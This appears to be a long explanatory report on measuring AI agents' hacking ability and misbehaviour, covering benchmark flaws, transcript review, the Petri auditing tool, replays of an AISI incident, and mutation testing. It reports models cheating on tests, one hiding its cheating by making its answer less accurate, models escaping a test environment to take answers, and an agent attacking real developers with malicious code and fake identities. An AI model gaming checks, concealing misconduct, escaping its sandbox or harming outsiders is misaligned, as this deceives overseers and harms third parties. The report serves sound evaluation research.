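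CyberGym's rule can reject valid findings. If an input triggers a different flaw, or if the official fix was incomplete, both the unpatched and patched versions crash and the agent fails. When Wang and colleagues examined inputs that still crashed a patched program, they found 10 previously unknown vulnerabilities and at least 17 incomplete fixes.

Scores on CyberGym have risen quickly. The best result in the original paper was 22 percent, for GPT-5. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 83 percent in 2026, and *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (Tian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites 84.5 percent for GLM-5.3 running in Claude Code. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor with 920 vulnerabilities that also tests whether agents can find and repair the flaws.

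### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Many benchmarks lack such safeguards. Zhu and colleagues studied 17 widely used ones and based the Agentic Benchmark Checklist on the problems they found. Its section on task validity covers, for example, whether the evaluators have cleared away data from earlier tasks, kept the answers out of the agent's reach and frozen the environment. The requirements for outcome validity depend on the scoring method. Evaluators who run tests on the agent's code must make sure the tests cover unusual cases, and those who use an AI judge must measure its accuracy. A final section covers reporting, including whether the developers admit known weaknesses and estimate their effect.

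The researchers applied the checklist to ten benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten fell short on reporting. Some of the flaws had large effects:

| Benchmark | Problem | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks (customer service) | Doing nothing passes any task where the correct response is to refuse | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
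| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming jobs) | Agents can overwrite the tests | An agent could score 100% without solving any task |
| KernelBench (code for graphics processors) | The test inputs vary too little | Overstates correctness by about 31 points |
| OSWorld, browser tasks (using a computer) | Websites have changed since its release | Understates one agent's score by 28 points |

The agent that did nothing on τ-bench beat one based on GPT-4o, which solved 35 percent of the airline tasks.

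Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench. One success check searched the database log for a command that makes the database pause, which attackers can use to extract information. But the command could appear in the log without having run, and this had inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points. Agents also passed one kind of task suspiciously often, which revealed that they could contact a server directly instead of making the vulnerable application contact it, as the task required. Closing that shortcut lowered success rates by 10 percent.

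A checklist cannot anticipate every shortcut. The overloaded server that CAISI found was a different loophole in CVE-Bench, and the benchmark's developers have since released another update to close several more. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes a benchmark that follows the checklist by having a separate agent calculate each score with standard code, never with code written by the agent under test. Another agent checks every run for signs of gaming, and the researchers compared its judgements with human ones.

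### Anthropic's test on a reduced Firefox

Even when an agent earns its score honestly, the score can mislead readers about the target. Anthropic turned an earlier trial, in which Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working attacks on Firefox flaws, into a formal test for Claude Mythos Preview. The model's system card, the developer's report of its test results, describes the test.

The evaluators gave the model crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147, sorted into 50 categories. Mozilla had already fixed the underlying bugs in Firefox 148. The target was SpiderMonkey, Firefox's JavaScript engine, running on its own with test code that imitated a content process. This setup lacked the browser's process sandbox and "other defense-in-depth mitigations", which the card does not list.

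To pass, the model had to read a secret and copy it to another folder, which JavaScript alone cannot do. It made five attempts for each category, 250 in all. An attempt earned full marks if the model ran code of its choice, and half marks if it only gained enough control to steer a crash. The card presents the results as a chart, and a third-party summary of it, *Firefox 147*, gives the figures:

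| Model | Ran its own code | Full or partial success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | About 0% | 4.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.8% | 15.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 72.4% | 84.0% |

Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 of the 250 attempts (72.4 percent), compared with two for Opus 4.6. But nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes used the same two bugs, whichever category it had started from, so the result is not evidence that it could exploit 72 percent of the bugs.

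Anthropic then repeated the test without those two bugs. Mythos Preview still did best, and across both versions of the test it exploited four different bugs, while Opus 4.6 exploited one. Sonnet 4.6 improved. After reading a few of its runs, Anthropic suspects that the model had recognised the two bugs as promising but could not exploit them, and did better once it had to try other bugs. A model's score can therefore depend heavily on which bugs the evaluators include.

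The test is strong evidence that Mythos Preview can turn a known crash into control of Firefox's JavaScript engine, which Opus 4.6 almost never managed. In a complete browser, an attacker with that control would still need a sandbox escape.

With the same bugs and the same amount of effort, the model's success rate at breaking into a full browser would presumably be lower than 72.4 percent, but the test doesn't measure how much lower. The test also doesn't show that the model is incapable of a complete attack, because nobody asked it to attempt one.

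In outside testing, Mythos Preview completed a simulated company network attack that would take an expert more than 10 hours. The simulated networks had no active defences, so Anthropic also limited its conclusion in the card, saying only that the model can attack small company networks with weak security.

### Finding cheating in the transcripts

Separating the success check from the agent does not help if the check accepts the wrong thing. Evaluators therefore also read transcripts, the records of what an agent wrote and did during a test. CAISI had too many to read by hand, so it gave several AI reviewers each transcript, the intended solution and a list of known kinds of cheating (*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*). Each reviewer rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported cases with an average rating of at least 5. People then confirmed the cases in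 which cheating had led to a pass.

*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, reports that models passed by cheating in at least 4.8 percent of runs on CAISI's version of CVE-Bench. The figure was 0.3 percent on Cybench, a set of puzzles from hacking competitions, where models looked up the answers online. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software bugs, 0.1 percent of runs passed after the model looked at later versions of the code, and 0.2 percent passed because the model made changes to satisfy the tests. The CVE-Bench figure comes from only 15 tasks, and several models used the same loopholes, so it reflects those tasks more than AI models in general.

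METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, found much higher rates on some tasks. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes two ways of choosing which runs to check by hand. On AI research tasks with no maximum score, the evaluators looked for implausibly high results. That doesn't work for pass-or-fail tasks, so for those they had another AI model look for signs of cheating. Both methods raised many false alarms and missed real cases. On one set of runs, the two methods found five cases in total, but only two were caught by both.

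OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7 percent of its runs on METR's general software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on the research tasks, perhaps because the model could see all of the scoring code. On one research task, it eventually cheated in every run. Telling it not to cheat made almost no difference. When METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans was what the user wanted, it answered no every time.

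More recent models still cheat, according to *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI used an AI monitor to check runs of its own hacking tests and found that every model tried to cheat in at least some of them. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1 percent of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The models did not reliably admit it when asked, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. AISI says it reviews transcripts by hand for all its published capability results and knows of no case in which cheating inflated them.

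A model can also make its cheating harder to spot. The Mythos Preview system card describes a case in which an earlier version of the model accidentally obtained the exact answer to an estimation problem by a forbidden method. The model then worked on the problem independently and reasoned that its final answer should not be too accurate. A search for implausibly good results would probably have missed this. Anthropic found such cover-ups in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions with earlier versions, and found no clear cases in the final version.

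### Should an unplanned solution count?

Evaluators who find cheating have to decide how to score it. METR (2026) tried three ways of scoring it for GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had caught cheating more often than any other public model tested with the same agent framework. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks, the longest of which take a person a whole day.

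| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

Each method depends on a doubtful assumption. Scoring cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have done the task properly. Scoring it as success assumes that cheating takes the same ability as the task. Excluding runs with cheating assumes that the remaining runs are equally informative, and it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most to the estimate.

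METR normally uses the first method, but considered none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other test results and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. A later update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that such abilities are also becoming harder to measure.

The main reason not to count unplanned solutions, as Hamin and Edelman explain, is that people use scores to make decisions about real-world use, and a loophole can raise a model's score without improving the skill being tested. For instance, overloading a server is little evidence that a model can exploit a subtle flaw.

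Some shortcuts take considerable skill. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model had found a way onto the internet during a hacking test called ExploitGym and had taken the answers from Hugging Face. *Reward Hacking and the Limits of Targeted Detection* (Park and Shih, 2026) suggests that escaping the test environment was arguably a better display of hacking ability than a perfect score would have been. Recording that run only as a failure could badly mislead an evaluator about how dangerous the model is.

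Both arguments seem right, but for different uses of the result. A score that compares models on a particular skill should exclude shortcuts that don't require it, while an assessment of what a model could do in the world should include them. Evaluators can report the two separately. Liang and colleagues checked five vulnerabilities their system reported in one project and found that two were valid and within the benchmark's scope, one was valid but outside it, and two were false. They reported a precision of 40 percent for the benchmark's purposes and 60 percent if any valid finding counts.

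Sometimes the unplanned behaviour is the only useful result. AISI once misconfigured a hacking test so that no model could solve it. The model under test ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems, and set off a security alert. Its score could only have been zero, but the attempt was evidence of what the model could do and how it might behave. A more serious case that July provided the same kinds of evidence. Agents in another AISI test acted against real people and organisations, as AISI's *Incident Report* details.

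## Judging model misbehaviour found in scenarios an agent wrote

When an AI agent looks for misbehaviour in another AI model, it can invent everything around the target, including its instructions, its tools and the tools' replies. If the agent reports that the model lied to its employer, the reviewer wants to know whether this reflects the model's dispositions, meaning the ways it tends to behave in general, or whether the scenario produced it. A scenario can do that in three ways:

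- It asks for the behaviour, openly or through a heavy hint.
- It leaves the model no other way to complete its task.
- It looks like a test, and the model behaves differently because of that.

UK AISI describes finding out whether a model will misbehave as "a significantly harder scientific problem" than finding out what it can do.

### How Petri builds a scenario

Petri, a free tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses an auditor model, a judge model and the target model being tested. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a plain-language description of what to investigate. The auditor turns it into a scenario and simulates everyone and everything the target interacts with. The judge then scores the conversation for deception and other misconduct. Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 models with 111 seed instructions.

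According to the online guide *Petri*, the auditor can rewrite the target's standing instructions, create tools that don't exist, and roll a conversation back to try another approach. Rolling back makes the search more efficient but complicates the counting, because one conversation can then have several branches. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 percent of branches and the auditor tries ten. If the branches are independent, the chance that at least one contains misbehaviour is:

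1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

Someone who counted whole conversations would report a rate of 40 percent for the same model.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) announced 70 new scenarios and measures to stop models from recognising a test. These measures include a classifier that flags implausible actions by the auditor, according to the guide's page on *Petri 2.0* (2026). The latest version, Petri 3.0, came out in May 2026, when Anthropic handed the project to Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, reports that it lets researchers adjust the auditor and the target separately and adds a component called Dish. Dish runs the target inside a real agent framework, such as Claude Code. The framework supplies its usual instructions and tools, but the auditor still writes the user's messages and the tools' replies.

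### Checking the scenario and the judge

To measure realism, Anthropic showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 pairs of transcripts, one from a Petri audit and one from real use of Claude Code, and asked which was more realistic. If audits looked just like real use, the model would pick them half the time. Across five scenarios about cheating on a task, it picked the audit 4.6 percent of the time. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code raised that rate to 32.8 percent.

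That is a large improvement, but the model still preferred the real transcript about two times in three. The measure is also only a proxy for what a target notices, since a target never sees a real conversation alongside the fake one. Anthropic found that the task itself became the main obstacle to realism in very high-stakes or implausible scenarios. A strange request still looks strange when the tools are real, so the scenarios that test for the most serious misconduct may be the hardest to make convincing.

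Petri's judge passes the most worrying transcripts to people for review. This should catch false alarms, but people are much less likely to see transcripts in which the judge missed something. The judge can miss misbehaviour when the target gives innocent-sounding reasons for its actions, as happened in AISI's July 2026 test.

### Replaying the July incident

AISI challenged several models to break into small simulated networks. It deliberately left internet access on and switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In the worst run, Claude Mythos 5 targeted a real software project whose developers had nothing to do with the test. It submitted malicious code and used fake identities to press the developers to accept it, but they did not.

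Nobody had asked for an attack on outsiders, but the scenario made one more likely. The instructions had mistakenly ruled out the intended route, and AISI acknowledged that this "pushed" the models towards more transgressive solutions, Cyber Daily reports. The model had also called the developers "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. If it attacked only because it mistook them for part of the exercise, the incident would be weak evidence of how it treats people it knows to be real.

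Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation for AISI by replaying the run with altered information:

1. They condensed the record of the run into a summary, stopping just before the model submitted its malicious code. Agent frameworks routinely do this when a task outgrows the amount of text a model can handle.
2. They replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones.
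3. They made up to 16 further edits to clarify that the target was a real person outside the test. Some stated this directly, while others removed details the model had misread.
4. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a version of Petri inventing the tools' replies. The replays had no internet access, and the cyber safeguards stayed off.
5. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the test's scope.

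Each model went through 225 replays, 25 for each even number of edits from 0 to 16. Changing one thing and rerunning the scenario serves much the same purpose as a negative control in software.

Edits telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower its attack rate. With all 16 edits in place, it continued the attack in every replay. After about four edits, however, when asked directly, it said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. A mistaken belief about the target therefore cannot fully explain the attack, although a model's answers may not match the reasoning that drives its actions.

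The researchers then added a section to the summary whose heading included "DO NOT ATTACK". Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 replays, which is troubling. But the fall from 25 to 3 also helps validate the experiment, because it shows that the model was using the summary and that the replays could detect a change in behaviour.

These samples are so small that a model with a true attack rate of 89 percent would attack in all 25 replays about one time in twenty. The researchers also applied the edits in random sets, so the results do not isolate the effect of any one fact. Their broad definition of continuing an attack included preparing a harmful action without carrying it out.

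The edits mainly clarified who the target was, so they did not show whether Mythos 5 would have left the developers alone if it had had a legitimate way to finish. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* offers some evidence from other runs. It reports that in some of the incidents AISI found, an agent chose the harmful route straight away even though it had instructions for the intended one.

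### The model's reasons

When asked whether the software's maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for saying no. In about 90 percent of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human developers keep such files. In some answers, it took the correct date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was fake.

Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid reason, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The model also reached that conclusion more often as the attack went on, even with all 16 edits in place. To see whether new evidence explained the shift, the researchers had another model, Claude Opus 5, examine the tool results from those 25 replays. It judged that the results were evidence against a connection between the maintainer and the test in 18 replays, evidence for a connection in one, and neither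 in six.

The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whichever conclusion lets it finish the task. They suspect training rewarded this, but they have no direct evidence because they lack details of the training.

Such reasoning can mislead a judge as well as a reviewer. Anthropic concluded that one of its monitors would probably not have flagged the behaviour in a separate incident involving Mythos 5, because the model's explanation made it look acceptable.

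### Anthropic's separate assessment

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) found that Mythos 5 took actions outside the test's scope in nine of its 43 runs. Anthropic also replayed the worst run. The table combines AISI's results with Anthropic's, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

| Replay by | Starting point | What changed | Result |
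|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Just before the malicious code | All 16 edits | 25 of 25 continued the attack |
| AISI | Just before the malicious code | All 16 edits and an order not to attack | 3 of 25 continued |
| Anthropic | Early in the run | Nothing | 83% began the attack |
| Anthropic | Early in the run | The model's own reasoning noted possible harm to real people | 13% began |
| Anthropic | Middle or late in the attack | Nothing | 2% stopped |
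| Anthropic | Middle or late in the attack | The record showed that the developers were real | 5% stopped |

The fall from 83 to 13 percent does not necessarily contradict AISI's finding, because the two organisations changed different things at different times. AISI's replays began after Mythos 5 had created an account and first approached the maintainer, so they are closer to Anthropic's later replays, where information about the developers also had little effect. Anthropic suggests that an attack gathers a kind of "momentum". Alternatively, the early edit may have worked because it put the concern into the model's own reasoning instead of just supplying a fact. The published comparisons do not separate the two explanations.

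Anthropic was assessing its own model, so it had a stake in the result. It acknowledged that a Claude model had simulated the tools' replies in the longer replays and that the replays might not match the original environment. It also acknowledged that it could not fully check its automatic classifiers by hand. AISI's study has a similar weakness, because Opus 5 acted as auditor, classified the results and was one of the models under test. METR is due to review the incident independently.

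### One hundred invented versions

Replaying one incident many times still tests only one scenario, so Järviniemi and colleagues used Petri to run 100 invented hacking challenges, each beginning with a summary of failed attempts. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge and, when it didn't try, looked at why.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
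|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The reasons behind a model's rate matter as much as the rate itself. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it saw obstacles, so it might attack if the task were easier. The rate for Opus 4.8 may be too low because 153 of its 200 runs hit a text-length limit before their planned end.

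A model that recognises the test can raise or lower the measured rate of misbehaviour. If it decides that its surroundings are fake, it may do things it would not do to real people, which makes it look worse than it is. In 89 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tools' results were fabricated. If a model instead suspects that someone is testing its conduct, it may behave unusually well. Mythos 5 raised this suspicion in only 2 percent of runs, but newer Claude models did so much more often.

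According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the newer models' lower attack rates, while AISI cannot rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised a test. AISI's caution seems right, because both explanations predict the same low rates. Telling the two explanations apart would take scenarios that these models do not recognise as tests.

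### Recording what would prove a claim wrong

A transcript of misbehaviour does not show what caused it. If the same scenario later produces no misbehaviour, the weakness may be gone, or the new conditions may not trigger it. *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having AI agents record an explanation with each weakness they find in coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

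Each record, which they call a vulnerability concept, includes:

- the mechanism by which the weakness leads to harm
- the condition that enables it
- an example and the harmful outcome
- the evidence that would refute the explanation

For example, the explanation in a record might be that an agent makes a privileged change because it fails to check who is asking. If a transcript shows the agent making that check, the explanation is wrong.

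One agent commits to an explanation before another designs the test, so the explanation cannot be invented to fit the result. The test runs in a fresh copy of the environment, and the testing agents may alter only the content that the scenario allows. Another agent then compares the transcript with the explanation and labels the explanation confirmed, falsified or inconclusive. A successful test does not confirm the explanation if the stated mechanism does not account for what happened.

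To join the final collection, a concept needs at least three confirmations, including one from a test that caused the harm. It must also satisfy:

(confirmations + 1) / (conclusive tests + 2) ≥ 0.6

Three confirmations and one refutation give 4/6, or about 0.67, which passes. A second refutation lowers this to 4/7, or about 0.57, and the concept fails. Inconclusive tests do not count. After every ten rounds, a separate critic reviews the records for poor hypotheses and for ways of satisfying the scoring without showing a real weakness.

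Mao and colleagues collected 117 concepts. Removing the critic reduced the success rate during the search only from 74.0 to 72.5 percent, but it reduced success on new cases by 17.8 points. The agents could apparently find attacks that worked without understanding why.

In each setup, the same AI model wrote the explanations, designed the tests and judged the transcripts, so much of the checking could repeat that model's own misunderstandings. The researchers got more independent evidence by trying to repair the weaknesses. A set of patches aimed at the enabling conditions reduced the success rate on one benchmark by 41 points, about 14 points more than the best general defence. This suggests that many of the conditions were real, though testing the patches together cannot confirm each one.

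AISI's replays show how useful it can be to state what evidence would refute an explanation. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it thought the maintainer was simulated, evidence that the maintainer was real should have stopped it, but it still attacked when given that evidence.

### Do contrived scenarios matter?

Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* raises the common objection that these tests usually set up a path for an attack, so they may show only that testers can lead a model into misconduct, not that it would misbehave on its own. The July test had open internet access, disabled safeguards and a faulty task. Engadget reports that AISI saw no clear sign that the same activity would occur outside testing.

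Evaluators have to look for rare behaviour deliberately. If a model misbehaves once in 100,000 conversations, an evaluator would need to examine about 300,000 randomly chosen ones for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. A search can find the behaviour much sooner by concentrating on the situations most likely to cause it. Anthropic (2026) describes its simulations as an active search of this kind. It also cites a case that occurred outside testing, in which an autonomous agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code.

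This is a convincing reason to run such scenarios, but predicting how often the misbehaviour would occur in ordinary use also requires knowing how often similar situations arise. If one real task in 10,000 resembled AISI's simulated challenges, and Mythos 5 behaved the same way in those tasks, it would attempt about six attacks per 100,000 real tasks, compared with 60 per 100 in the simulations. The one in 10,000 is only an illustration, and running more invented scenarios would not reveal the true figure.

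A model's statement that it is in a simulation is also not a good reason to dismiss what it did. Järviniemi and colleagues note that OpenAI found such statements in 0.76 percent of its models' real internal work. They advise evaluators to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model says nothing around it is real.

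## Measuring how often the checks themselves are wrong

Peng and colleagues found that their analyser rejected between 6 and 30 percent of the real bugs in some test programs. They could measure this only because they knew in advance which bugs those programs contained. A reviewer assessing new findings has no such list, so researchers put known faults into programs and count how many a check detects. Mutation testing is the oldest systematic way to do this.

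### How mutation testing works

Mutation testing goes back to *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978). A tester makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small deliberate change, such as a "less than" sign turned into "greater than". The tester runs the program's tests on every mutant. A test that passes on the original but fails on a mutant has detected the change.

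Real mistakes are often larger than one symbol, so the method depends on two assumptions. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues set out the first in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, which is that a competent programmer's faulty program is close to a correct one. The second is the coupling effect, in which tests that uncover simple errors often uncover much more complex ones.

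*Lecture 2*, a set of university course notes, uses the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. The function returns *a* if *a* < *b*, and *b* otherwise. The table shows what the original and three mutants return for three pairs of numbers.

| Version | (3, 3) | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| "<" becomes ">" | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Always return *b* | 3 | 1 | 2 |
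| "<" becomes "≤" | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The last mutant behaves differently inside the function only when the two numbers are equal, and then it makes no difference which one the function returns. Testers call this an equivalent mutant, and no test can detect it. The mutation score leaves such mutants out:

mutation score = mutants detected / mutants that really change behaviour

A test using only (3, 3) scores 0/2, one using (2, 1) scores 1/2, and one using (1, 2) scores 2/2. If the tester also counted the equivalent mutant, even the best possible test would score only 2/3.

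The score also depends on how the test checks the function's output. A test that runs the function on (1, 2) but never checks the result detects nothing and scores zero. Code coverage would not reveal the problem, because the test still runs the function.

No program can recognise every equivalent mutant, and mistakes distort the score. Suppose a tester using only (2, 1) wrongly decides that "always return *b*" is equivalent. The score rises from 1/2 to 1/1, although the test is no better. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) describes this kind of bias as significant. The paper tests language models on 3,302 pairs of Java methods and 1,088 pairs in C.

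### How a mutant differs from an agent's edit

A mutant is a known change made to examine the tests. It can look identical in the code to an agent's edit. For example, T-Fuzz reverses conditional jumps to get past a program's checks, and mutation tools also flip branches. But an agent edits its target to demonstrate a flaw, and the reviewer has to establish what the edit did.

If the edited copy crashes and the original does not, mutation testing counts this as a success because the test detected the change. In a red-team finding, the same result is a reason to suspect that the agent's edit caused the crash.

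### Whether mutants resemble real faults

A high mutation score is useful only if tests that detect mutants also detect real faults. Early evidence for this link was limited. Andrews and colleagues (2005) concluded that mutants were similar to real faults, but only one of their programs contained real faults, and it had fewer than 6,000 lines. A later study of the same program, using a different mutation tool, found only a weak correlation.

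Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, used 357 real faults from five Java programs totaling 321,000 lines. For each fault, they compared the developers' tests with and without a test that exposes it. If mutants can stand in for the fault, the tests should also detect more mutants when that one is added. This happened for 73 percent of the faults.

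The researchers examined the other 95 faults by hand. Better mutation rules could have represented 32 of them, but 63 matched no obvious kind of small change. More than half of the 63 came from a wrong algorithm. Three came from broken preconditions or similar rules, for example when a program used a library's data structure with unsuitable keys. Agent-written harnesses often fail in this way, so a good mutation score may be little evidence that a check would catch such failures.

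A set of tests could also miss an important fault with almost no effect on its mutation score. When the added test ran no new code, it detected only two extra mutants on average, and 40 percent of such tests detected none.

Just and colleagues also generated 35,141 sets of tests automatically. Sets that caught a real fault tended to have higher mutation scores than sets that missed it, even when the comparison covered only code that both had run. In four of the five programs, the mutation score predicted fault detection better than coverage did. This is good evidence for using mutants to compare sets of tests, at least for ordinary faults in well-tested Java programs.

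*Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (Görz, Mathis and colleagues, 2022) found a similar proportion for vulnerabilities. Of 100 recent vulnerabilities fixed in C and C++ projects, 71 would have been brought back by one of the paper's mutations. For instance, one fix added a requirement that a size be at least 4, and changing the 4 to 0 undoes it. Some of the other mutations would also have broken the program's normal functions, making them easier to notice than the original flaw.

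### Planting vulnerabilities

A mutation tool does not know whether any input can trigger the change it makes. Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues (2016), in *LAVA*, wanted planted bugs that each came with an input to prove that they worked. LAVA creates them in four steps:

1. It runs a program on a sample file and follows each byte of the file through the program.
2. It looks for bytes that the program copies but barely uses, so that changing them will not send the program down a different path.
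3. At a later point in the run, it adds code that corrupts a memory access if those bytes have a particular value.
4. It rebuilds the program and checks that a file with that value causes a crash.

The last step is necessary because many attempts fail. The share of candidate bugs that worked, out of 2,000 tried in each of four programs, ranged from 9.6 percent in the command shell bash to 53.2 percent in readelf, which displays the structure of program files.

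LAVA-M, the set of four small utilities that Peng and colleagues later used, contains 2,265 of these bugs. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues gave a fuzzer and a symbolic-execution tool five hours on each utility. Together the tools found 41 bugs, or 1.8 percent. But 2,136 of the bugs were in one utility, and many of those shared a location where the symbolic-execution tool could find only one. In the other three utilities, the tools found 23 of 129 bugs, or 18 percent. A miss rate can therefore depend heavily on where the planted bugs are.

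Planting bugs also created unintended ones. LAVA's added code sometimes used memory the program had already released, or followed a pointer the program had not yet set. The tools under test found some of these bugs, and the researchers had to remove the bugs and run the tests again. An evaluator who had only the list of planted bugs might have marked those reports as false alarms, even though the errors were real.

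Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues measured only how many bugs the tools missed. They thought false alarms would be trivial to measure for any tool that produces a crashing input, since an evaluator can rerun the input on a build that detects memory errors. Rerunning the input works for a complete program, but a faulty harness can crash again on every replay, so the rerun wouldn't reveal the false alarm.

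### Planted bugs are easier to find

*Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (Bundt, Fasano and colleagues, 2022) ran eight fuzzers on 20 programs with planted bugs, using more than 80 years of processor time. Sixteen of the programs came from Rode0day, a bug-finding competition that planted bugs with newer versions of LAVA and a few other methods. The same programs also contained at least 50 natural bugs that other people had already reported. The fuzzers found many of the planted bugs and none of the 50 natural ones.

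The experiment's settings explain part of this. Most of the natural bugs were noticeable only with AddressSanitizer, which the researchers had left out because LAVA's bugs crash a program even without it. Another 17 bugs, in the network tool tcpdump, could occur only with command-line options that the experiment did not use, so no fuzzer could have found them.

Location explains more of the difference. In the three programs with known natural bugs, 172 of the 204 planted bugs were at most one step away from code that fuzzers typically reached within an hour. LAVA can plant bugs only along a path that a sample file has taken, so they tend to be close to commonly executed code. In the database program SQLite, the inputs for known natural bugs ran 10,454 blocks of code, and the fuzzers never reached 34 percent of those blocks.

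Some planted bugs also had a weakness that a fuzzer could exploit without getting better at finding real bugs. Most of them are triggered by a particular four-byte number that appears in the compiled program. In one group of experiments, the fuzzer AFL found 15 of 861 bugs on its own and 655 when given a list of numbers extracted from the program.

The natural bugs were also a biased sample. Developers and researchers had tested these programs for years and fixed the easy-to-find bugs, so the remaining ones were probably harder to find than average. Even so, improved fuzzers found three of the four natural bugs in one program in a later experiment.

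Andrews and colleagues had found the opposite pattern with hand-planted faults, which seemed harder to detect than real ones. How hard a planted fault is to detect evidently depends on how someone chose it. A fuzzer that finds 80 percent of LAVA's bugs may be better than one that finds 40 percent, but neither figure estimates the share of natural bugs that fuzzer would find.

### Mutation analysis of fuzzers

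Görz and colleagues made changes throughout each program instead of planting bugs along known paths. They applied 31 kinds of mutation to code from six open-source projects, including curl, and produced 141,278 mutants. Some mutants imitated common programming mistakes, while others created memory errors, for example by altering calls that allocate or release memory.

Testing each mutant separately would have taken too long, so the researchers combined changes that were unlikely to affect each other into 37,146 larger mutants. They separated the changes again when they needed to identify which one had caused a crash. Even so, assessing one fuzzer took about four years of processor time.

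When a fuzzer reported a crash, the researchers reran the input on ordinary builds of the original program and the mutant. They counted a detection only if the original finished without an error and the mutant ended differently. Without this check, a fuzzer that reported a crash on every run would earn a perfect score, and a crash caused by the fuzzer's special build of the program could count as a detection. CyberGym's scoring rule is similar, with the vulnerable program in place of the mutant and the fixed program in place of the original.

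The best fuzzer, AFL++, ran the changed code in 30.9 percent of the mutants and detected 28.3 percent of those:

0.309 × 0.283 ≈ 8.7 percent of all mutants

The paper's exact counts give 8.8 percent. Adding AddressSanitizer raised this only to 9.1 percent.

Equivalent mutants account for little of the shortfall. The researchers examined 100 mutants that had survived a full day of fuzzing:

| What the change did | Mutants |
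|---|---|
| Nothing that any test could detect | 11 |
| Might cause a crash | 5 |
| Changed the program's behaviour, but probably without a crash | 84 |

If the sample is typical, leaving out the equivalent mutants would raise AFL++'s score on the code it reached from 28 to about 31 percent. Most of the other undetected mutants in the sample gave wrong results without crashing. More fuzzing would not help much with those, because the success check detects only crashes. Some vulnerabilities also cause no crash, such as one that shows private data to the wrong user.

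### Using language models to write mutants

Traditional tools apply the same simple changes everywhere and produce many mutants that nobody cares about. Meta, the owner of Facebook, asks a language model for mutants that resemble faults it has already had. Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, describe its system, ACH, which they used to guard against privacy faults. One model, Llama 3.1 70B, does three jobs:

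- It writes a version of the code with a fault like one from Meta's records.
- It judges whether that version is equivalent to the original.
- It writes a test that should pass on the original and fail on the faulty version.

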